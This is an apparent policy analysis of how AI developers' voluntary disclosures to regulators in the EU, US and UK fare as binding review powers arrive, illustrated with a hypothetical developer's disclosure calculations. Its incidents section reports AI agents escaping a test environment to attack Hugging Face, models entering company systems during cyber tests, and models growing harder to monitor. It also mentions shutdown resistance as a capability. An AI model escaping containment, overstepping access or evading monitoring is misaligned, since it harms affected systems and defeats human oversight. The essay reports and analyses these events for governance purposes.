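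Small reports can still be useful. Emergency crews need to know which buildings contain acid, and a pilot's minor slip may reveal a confusing chart that could later cause a crash. A report of a near-miss with an AI agent could be useful in the same way. Officials can learn from minor aviation reports because the reports describe causes, whereas GTE's 511 missing notices mostly repeated one oversight. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of their importance. A better test is whether they reveal problems that could cause serious harm and that the regulator would not otherwise have found.

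An example of the second complaint comes from a different FAA programme, in which airlines rather than their employees disclose violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. Airlines that used the programme were supposed to have stopped the violation, but Southwest kept flying the planes for several more days, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In testimony in 2008, the Transportation Department's Inspector General blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the airline and the local FAA office. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

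The airline's voluntary report was important. The failure came when an official treated the disclosure as though it had ended the violation. The regulators Toffel and Short studied did better because they kept watching the facilities with bad records. Guerrero and Innes's finding on limited immunity also suggests that leniency need not shelter offenders. But the EPA's inspectors had years of records to help them tell good facilities from bad ones. A new AI regulator would have few, and in its first years it may struggle to tell the developers that report most from those that have merely learned what it likes to hear.

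## The European Union: informal cooperation followed by binding powers

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the market. The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine those companies began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Commission's AI Office relied on cooperation and had time to get to know developers. This makes the EU the clearest case so far of a voluntary stage turning into a binding one.

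### What was already law in the informal year

Cooperation during this year was not entirely voluntary, because providers already had legal duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the amended Act, shows that the chapter containing these duties applied from August 2025, as did the confidentiality rule in Article 78. The articles that let the Commission demand information, evaluate models and fine their providers did not apply until a year later.

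Every provider had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train its model. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", also had to evaluate the models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). They had to notify the Commission once they knew they were developing such a model. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

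Companies could choose whether to attend what the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues and whether to let officials test their models. A company that concealed a serious incident might have broken the law, but nobody could make it answer questions about the incident. The year still counts as a voluntary stage because the Commission could not compel companies to do anything.

Companies could also choose whether to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

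Signatories to the safety chapter write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they manage the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must state who oversees those risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides assurance that the controls work. Outsiders seldom learn this about a company. But the earliest information the Act entitles the AI Office to receive is only a notice that a company is developing a systemic-risk model, which companies must give whether or not they sign the Code. Companies file incident reports only after something has gone wrong.

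### What companies shared before August 2026

In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The hesitation extended to the training summary, which the law already required. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* similarly described several major developers as slow to comply.

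Large companies may have feared what the office would do with their information once its powers began. The training summary is a poor test of this, because companies have to publish it and copyright owners may read it as closely as any regulator. The structure of the fines counts slightly against the idea. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover below €500 million risks a larger share of its turnover than a bigger one. If fear of fines had been the main influence, smaller providers should have been more reluctant. The evidence that they weren't is one official's impression, and they may have had less to reveal. It is at least as likely that companies shared little because staying silent had no consequences for them that year.

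The Commission's negotiations over model access slightly support the fear of carry-over. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model. The Commission would soon be able to fine Anthropic, unlike the UK's AISI, which Anthropic had already allowed to test Mythos.

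There are other explanations. AISI specialises in such tests, whereas the Commission had not yet decided which of its departments would use the access OpenAI was offering. The Commission's spokesperson gave no details of how it would keep that access secure, and he avoided saying whether it had asked for access to Mythos. OpenAI made its offer even though it faced the same future powers.

### From dialogue to fine

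The AI Office can now move in steps from talking with a provider to using compulsory powers. It may choose to start with a structured dialogue, in which it asks the provider about matters such as internal testing and safeguards. Article 101, which lists the grounds for fining model providers, contains no penalty for declining to take part, so the dialogue is a small voluntary step within the binding stage.

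Under Article 91, the Commission can then request the documentation that providers must keep, along with anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Such an evaluation could uncover Tarn's jailbreak, and it might even fill the gap left by Tarn's cancelled experiment.

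Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to fix its model, or to have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine.

The Commission can impose the fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, shows a five-year limit on imposing fines.

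A provider can avoid some of this by offering commitments during a structured dialogue about possible measures. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. When it sets a fine, it must also take into account such commitments and those made under the Code.

Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, does not mention self-reporting. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems (the products built on models), lists both self-reporting and cooperation with the authorities as factors. The Commission could still reduce a model provider's fine for self-reporting, since fines must be proportionate. But unlike a company using the EPA's Audit Policy, the provider can't calculate the reduction in advance.

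### Using what companies said informally

Nothing in Articles 88 to 94, which govern the supervision of model providers, or in Article 101 prevents the Commission from using what it learned during the informal year. The implementing regulation's provisions on evaluations, proceedings, access to the file and business secrets do not prevent this either.

Those provisions mainly restrict disclosure. The Commission must protect business secrets in its file, and any outside experts it appoints must keep what they see confidential. Like a mediator's promise not to tell outsiders, these duties leave the recipient free to act on the information. The regulation's limits on access to the file also expressly leave the Commission free to use "information necessary to prove an infringement".

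The closest provision to a use restriction is Article 75a, a new article on AI systems, which limits the use of information collected under it to the purposes of the Act. The article does not cover models, and even if it did, it would give model providers little protection, because enforcement is one of those purposes.

These articles don't provide for staff separation either. The same AI Office holds the dialogues and enforces the rules. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls the dialogues a "first tool of choice to assess compliance" and plans to continue and perhaps intensify them. Information from the dialogues is therefore meant to carry over into enforcement. It can also reach national authorities. If a national authority investigating a high-risk AI system can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it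 can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

The Commission promised, in an announcement carried by EUbusiness, that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with providers, especially those that had signed the Code, to help them comply. A signatory might reasonably expect officials to be patient and treat it as acting in good faith while it finished that work. But this wouldn't restrict what officials may do later with what the company told them.

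The Commission would find it harder to fine a provider for conduct that ended before August 2026, because Article 101 did not apply then. An early admission could still be useful evidence if the conduct continued. Suppose Tarn told officials in May 2026 that it hadn't tested whether a released model would help with chemical weapons, and it still hadn't done so in October. The admission would help show that Tarn knew about the gap and was therefore at least negligent.

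### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, though accounts differ on the day. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and was well placed to know when the requests arrived, dates the first ones to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission made its own statement on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

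One set of requests concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, later said that the office had asked the largest companies what safeguards they had, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both received formal questions even though they had signed the Code and had been talking to the Commission. By November the companies had replied and the office was analysing the answers.

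The other set went to more than 30 companies that, according to the Mondaq commentary, had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The office asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

This second set is the best evidence so far that companies face consequences for staying out of the voluntary stage. The office seems to have treated silence much as the suspicious reviewer does in the theory of unravelling, by looking first at the companies it knew least about. A provider that had attended the dialogues but was late with its summary apparently fell outside the group. The only consequence was a letter, however. Anyone could also see that the summaries were missing, but officials can't draw up a similar list of companies that have failed to mention a jailbreak. Some of the 30 may not have broken any rule, if all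 their models date from before August 2025.

### Whether a "simple request" can go unanswered

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the amended Act, that phrase has a technical meaning that could mislead a model provider.

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can question the operators of AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can do so by simple request or by decision. An operator need not answer a simple request, but can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes how national governments added this arrangement while negotiating the amendments to the AI Act.

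Article 91 gives model providers no such choice. They "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. Since the August letters were requests for information about the duties of model providers, including the special duties for systemic risk, Article 91 is their natural legal basis, whatever their title. Recipients can check this in the letter itself, which must cite its legal basis.

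| | Request to a model provider (Article 91) | Simple request about an AI system (Article 75a) | Decision about an AI system (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not answering | €15 million or 3% of turnover | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

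For large companies, each maximum is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

The rule for simple requests about AI systems discourages candour. An honest answer carries no penalty, but a company may not be sure that its answer is right, especially when estimating how often a safeguard fails. Saying nothing removes that risk, so a cautious lawyer would recommend a short answer or none. Silence may only delay an answer, though, since the office can follow up with a binding decision. The Act is also unclear about partial answers. The warning in a simple request covers only incorrect or misleading information, while Article 75c allows fines for incomplete replies to any request.

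Model providers have better incentives to disclose. Article 101 covers incomplete answers as well as false ones, so a company that reports only its favourable tests risks a fine, and refusing to answer is no safer. But a provider that wants to hide something would do better to send a plausible, incomplete answer than to refuse openly, and how well the threat of a fine deters this depends on the office's ability to check the answer.

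### Questions about incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Two days before the enforcement powers began, a Commission official said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The official added that the Commission might follow up "more formally".

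It did so on 6 November, when the AI Office sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

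Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This is compatible with the official's July statement, because a company can report its best-known incidents promptly and leave out others. But it isn't good evidence that companies deliberately withheld incidents. Virkkunen's explanation was that companies sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing.

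The incidents had been in the news for months, so the Commission would surely have asked about them even if companies had not briefed it informally in July. The formal questions it sent those companies in November, on the same subject, are therefore weak evidence that it used information from the briefings. A company's lawyers would learn more from seeing how the office handled an incident that it knew about only because the company had disclosed it voluntarily.

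The incidents also exposed a limit on the Act's reach before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept this view, a company must report an agent that gets out and causes serious harm, but perhaps not one that its engineers stop in time. Reporting such near-misses in unreleased models may therefore have remained voluntary after August 2026.

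### How the new powers change the calculation

During the informal year, a provider that revealed a flaw gave evidence to an office that would soon be able to restrict its model, while one that kept quiet faced no immediate fine. Tarn's example predicts that, if detection was unlikely, companies withheld even the problems they wanted help with.

Since August 2026, a company has risked a fine if it conceals the answer to a specific question, so companies should be more likely to disclose recorded test results. A provider that expects the office to ask for its results also has a reason to disclose them first, because it can then fix the flaw and offer commitments before officials decide what to demand. Companies should be hardly more likely to disclose an engineer's unrecorded doubts, which officials may never think to ask about. Comparing what companies disclosed before and after August 2026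 could roughly test both predictions.

Advisers to providers have focused on the risk of answering badly. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative, and takes the requests to mean that the office now expects companies to have used the year to prepare. The Mondaq commentary recommends that companies thoroughly check every response before submitting it, and keep incident records and risk assessments that can withstand scrutiny. This advice is sensible and should make answers more accurate, but it may also remove the tentative remarks an engineer would have made in an informal meeting, which are often the first sign of a problem.

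Campaigners worry more about what companies leave out. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

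The office may not have enough staff to verify much. In July 2026 it had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which would raise the chance of detection where a missed flaw could do the most harm. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may be its best chance of learning that engineers called the safeguards inadequate in a meeting.

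Better verification and tougher penalties could have opposite effects on candour. Verification makes it riskier for a company to stay silent about a flaw, whereas heavier sanctions for every flaw the office learns about could discourage reporting, as a longer delay did in Tarn's example. If the office wants to make an early example of a company, it would be safer to choose one that gave a misleading answer than one that admitted a problem in a dialogue.

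## The United States and the United Kingdom: voluntary testing with an uncertain successor

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national law that makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model. Developers don't know whether a binding review of new models will ever be introduced in either country, who would carry it out, or what that body could do with information they have already shared. Those selling models in the EU, by contrast, knew a year in advance when the Commission's powers would begin.

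### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government test their models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect new instructions from the Commerce Secretary. The agreements also cover assessments after release, joint research, and testing in classified settings. Officials from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

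CAISI has no power to block a release, demand a test log or fine a company that refuses to work with it. If its testers had told Tarn that its chemical safeguards were inadequate, Tarn could still have released the model on schedule. Disclosing a problem to CAISI therefore seems to carry little risk for a company, as long as the information stays within CAISI. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls.

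NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't separate those done before release from those done afterwards. NIST also didn't report how often developers volunteered a problem that the testers would otherwise have missed, which would be a better measure of candour.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an alarming ability to find and exploit software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review mandatory. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government 90 days with each model. The final order asks for up to 30 days of access and leaves participation voluntary.

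Under section 3, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) develops classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, along with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one agency both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors.

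Because the threshold is secret, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies, and asking reveals that it may have something unusual. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to incremental versions. A developer that prefers to stay out could therefore present a new model as a minor update.

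The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so Tarn's failed chemical safeguards wouldn't make its model a covered one. Tarn could still report the failures to CAISI if it had an agreement. If the model qualified because of its hacking ability, officials might find the chemical problem during their 30 days, depending on what the terms of access let them test.

Law firms describe that period differently. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats it as 30 days before public release. The wording that Ropes & Gray quote sets it at "up to" 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under that wording, the government could see a model well before the public launch, but a developer could also give it much less than 30 days. Sacks argued that companies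 could avoid any delay by fitting the review around their other preparations, in which case taking part would be a small burden.

Access is subject to "protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", among others. "Use" could mean a real use restriction or only a ban on the government running the developer's model for its own purposes. The order leaves that question to a separate framework.

The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

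Some companies know more about the framework than the public does. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups calling for the framework to be published, and reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Lawyers at a large company may therefore know what "use" means in the framework. A small developer that hasn't seen it should probably assume the term gives it no protection.

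### Why the order can't settle what comes later

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it doesn't prevent a binding review from following.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Congress can override it by passing a conflicting law, and the president who issued it or a later one can revoke it. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers training very large models to notify the government and share their safety test results.

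The order's terms on use and nondisclosure are vulnerable for the same reason. Congress could require agencies to give a new regulator everything they had received. A company with a signed agreement might then sue the government for breach of contract, but even if it won damages, the regulator would still have the company's information.

Without new legislation from Congress, the president probably can't force developers to submit models for testing. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, consider the existing laws he might use. The most promising is the Defense Production Act, which Biden relied on, but it mainly concerns the supply of goods for national defence. The Act lets officials gather information from industry, including by inspecting a firm's books, but Ball and Frazier argue that this power doesn't neatly cover compelling a firm to hand over a model. Two other laws, one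 covering economic emergencies and one covering communications, would need interpretations that courts would be unlikely to accept.

Section 3(c) also limits only section 3, so the government can still use powers from other sources. The government used such powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Two restricted launches

On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the government blocked their release to any foreign national. Anthropic withdrew both models from the market.

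OpenAI then briefed the government on its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's 26 June statement that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

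The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion, as does the journalist Timothy Lee in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). "Licensing" is a little too strong a word for two cases, in one of which the company agreed to a request. But a developer deciding what to tell officials would be sensible to plan for the possibility that they will restrict its release.

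OpenAI's experience is the closest real case to the delay in Tarn's example. It told officials about GPT-5.6's capabilities and then waited 12 days for permission to launch the model widely. Staying silent might not have avoided the wait, because officials would have noticed the model as soon as it went on sale. Anthropic had already launched its models when the government acted, and it fared worse, which suggests that early disclosure might have been the less damaging choice.

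The comparison is weak because Anthropic had not been secretive. Ball and Frazier report that the company had given the government access to an earlier version of Mythos after negotiations with the White House. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, so officials may have treated it more harshly for reasons unrelated to disclosure.

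None of these accounts shows that officials used CAISI's results to impose the export controls. But CAISI's testers and the officials who enforce those controls both work for the Commerce Secretary, and NIST's announcement of the agreements doesn't mention any separation between the two staffs.

### Other officials who can demand the files

The United States has no binding review of AI releases, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can investigate developers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and will probably compel executives to testify and produce documents. Ferguson is also a vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

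A promise from CAISI would do little to protect a developer from such an investigation. If Tarn writes a report on its 12 failures and sends CAISI a copy, the FTC can still ask Tarn for the original. A use restriction would stop CAISI from passing the report on, but it wouldn't make Tarn's own records secret. Tarn's lawyers might therefore prefer an informal conversation to a written report, and CAISI would then have less to work from.

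The administration's preferred alternative to regulation will create more such records. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's commitments, which include internal controls, a team to check them and an independent external audit. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines the companies and officials agreed on in December. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

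The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. But a later investigator could use an auditor's report to decide where to look, which should make detection more likely in any review that follows. Companies know this and may press their auditors to word the reports blandly.

### How an uncertain review affects disclosure

Tarn's example shows how the possibility of a review alone changes what a developer discloses. Suppose Tarn thinks there is a chance p that a binding review will reach its model, with everything else as before. Disclosing problem B, which brought a net gain of 5 when no review followed, now has an expected loss of 40p − 5. Silence has an expected loss of 50pq, where q is again the probability of detection.

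If Tarn expects a weak reviewer that would find 10 per cent of problems, it stops disclosing B once p exceeds about 0.14. If it expects a strong reviewer that would find 95 per cent of problems, it starts disclosing A only when p exceeds two-thirds. A proposal for a weak review can therefore reduce disclosure even when it is unlikely to become law, whereas a proposal for a strong review increases disclosure only once it looks likely to pass.

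For many flaws, p is probably very small. Congress takes years to create a regulator, and by then Tarn will have replaced the model several times. Information about the company itself remains damaging for longer. If Tarn's management overruled its safety team in 2026, a regulator in 2029 could still treat that as a reason to distrust the company. The possibility of a future review should therefore discourage frank accounts of how a company makes decisions more than any other disclosure.

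Developers might also cooperate to prevent a binding review. Ball and Frazier argue that a voluntary system has the best chance of keeping a mandatory one "off the table". This encourages companies to take part visibly but gives them little reason to report alarming findings, which would strengthen the case for a law. Each company also benefits if the others cooperate while it does not. OpenAI, however, has called for a law, which The Decoder attributes partly to safety concerns and partly to the advantage that mandatory reviews would give large, well-funded companies.

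### What Congress might put in its place

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the leading proposals, which differ considerably in what they would do with information that developers have already volunteered.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a finding that a developer volunteered to CAISI could reach the Secretary and inform such an order, unless Congress or an agreement prevented it.

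That may not discourage much disclosure. The threshold for an emergency order is high, and Tarn's 12 failures would probably fall well short of it. A developer with a much more dangerous finding has more reason to fear an order, but its staff may also be frightened enough to want help. The bill's audits and incident reports would also make withholding a finding riskier. Of the main proposals, this one seems the least likely to damage CAISI's relations with developers over ordinary flaws.

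Other proposals would make government testing compulsory. OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, and Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models. Congress could require the test without giving CAISI the power to block release. CAISI could then use everything it had learned earlier, but it could not impose the delay that gives Tarn a reason not to disclose.

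Tarn would then behave much as it did with no review, disclosing B to get the advice and keeping quiet about A. But Tarn could no longer refuse access, so CAISI would have a good chance of finding A itself. Tarn would still not have to fix A, though publication of the result or another authority, such as the FTC, could pressure it to do so. This design would mostly help officials learn what tests can reveal, and they would still depend on goodwill for the rest.

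The much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. Developers would presumably need that agency's approval to continue.

The bill defines superintelligence partly by capabilities that safety evaluations measure, such as accelerating AI research, breaking into secured systems or continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. A developer that had told CAISI its model could break into secured systems might have supplied the evidence that the model met part of the definition. Developers who thought the bill likely to pass would have a strong reason to stop volunteering such results, and perhaps to stop running the tests that produce them.

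Some proposals could also unintentionally obstruct testing. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who disable technical safeguards, and Warner's bill would prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls. CAISI's testers depend on models with reduced safeguards and on tools for bypassing the safeguards that remain. Without an exemption for testing, a company's lawyers might advise its engineers to stop supplying either.

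The November 2026 elections made legislation more likely, but perhaps not by much. Democrats won majorities in Congress, and in an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation and can veto it until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in January 2027 must also be reintroduced.

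The FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor and 11 co-sponsors from both parties, so a similar law seems the most plausible successor. An approval regime like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill looks very unlikely before 2029. A developer should probably give some weight to the prospect of mandatory incident reporting, but little to that of mandatory approval.

### State laws that already apply

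Some American states have passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

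The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, but gives public bodies powers to check their claims. The report also warns that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. For now, a developer that leaves something out of a report to California probably runs a fairly low risk of being caught.

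A state attorney general who wanted to read what Tarn had sent to CAISI would do better to ask Tarn than CAISI. State courts generally can't force a federal agency to produce documents, and federal agencies can withhold confidential business information from public-records requests. Tarn has less protection, because a state investigator with the power to demand relevant company records could ask for its copy, just as the FTC could. The exception is classified results, which Tarn couldn't lawfully hand over. These conclusions are inferences from general American law, not from an actual dispute over CAISI's files.

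SB 53 makes such a request easier by requiring the report on a new model to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If those evaluators include CAISI, an investigator can learn from the report that the government tested the model and then ask the company what the testers found.

The state laws may not last. Ropes & Gray notes that Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation, and that the White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026. A developer that discloses something to CAISI today therefore has to consider that state investigators may lose their powers and that federal investigators may gain new ones.

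### Britain's testers and the American request

AISI has no power over releases either, and the British government has not introduced a frontier AI bill that would allow AISI or any other body to require testing. Developers therefore have no draft showing how a future British regulator might treat what they have already told AISI.

In September 2026, the main threat to AISI's access came from the US government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, drawing on a Politico report, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

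Anthropic described its Mythos 5.1 model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and did not give it to AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

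The American request explains why Anthropic held back that autumn much better than fear of future British regulation does, though someone counting AISI's tests might have concluded it was fear. A developer can fail to disclose for reasons unrelated to its own incentives, and in this case the reason became public only because somebody told a journalist.

A British law might not have given AISI access to the model. Parliament can impose duties on companies that sell models in Britain, but it would find it harder to regulate a model that an American company supplies only to American organisations. AISI may therefore depend on companies' goodwill for access to the most sensitive models, even if Parliament legislates.

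AISI's role might also change. Business Standard reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed during a visit to the United Nations in September that AISI play a leading part in AI regulation and safety. If AISI became a regulator, its officials could use information they had received as advisers in enforcement, as the AI Office's staff now can. Companies might become more cautious with AISI as soon as they thought this likely. The government could reduce that risk by giving any new powers to a separate body and deciding in advance which of AISI's files that body could see.

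### The regimes compared

The next table compares these arrangements with the EU's. The entries on detection are rough judgements. The carry-over entries for the American bills are inferred from who would hold the new powers, and they could change if Congress added limits on use.

| Regime | Carry-over of volunteered information | Chance of detecting what a developer kept back | Penalties and powers over release |
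|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since August 2026 | Unrestricted within the AI Office | Fair for recorded tests, low for unrecorded doubts | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; can restrict or recall a model |
| US, CAISI agreements | No release review to carry over to, but the same department enforces export controls | Depends on the access the developer allows | None for CAISI |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Depends on an unpublished framework | Good for cyber capabilities, low for other problems | None under the order; the government has used export controls separately |
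| California, SB 53 | The state could probably demand the developer's own copies | Fairly low at present | Up to $1 million per violation; no approval needed for release |
| US, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Easy, because CAISI is in the Commerce Secretary's department | Higher, because of audits and incident reports | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model |
| US, mandatory CAISI test without a veto (proposed) | Full, because CAISI would run both stages | High for anything a test can reveal | No power to block release |
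| US, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Earlier test results could show that the ban covers a model | Unknown until the agency exists | Ban on release and a pause in advanced development |
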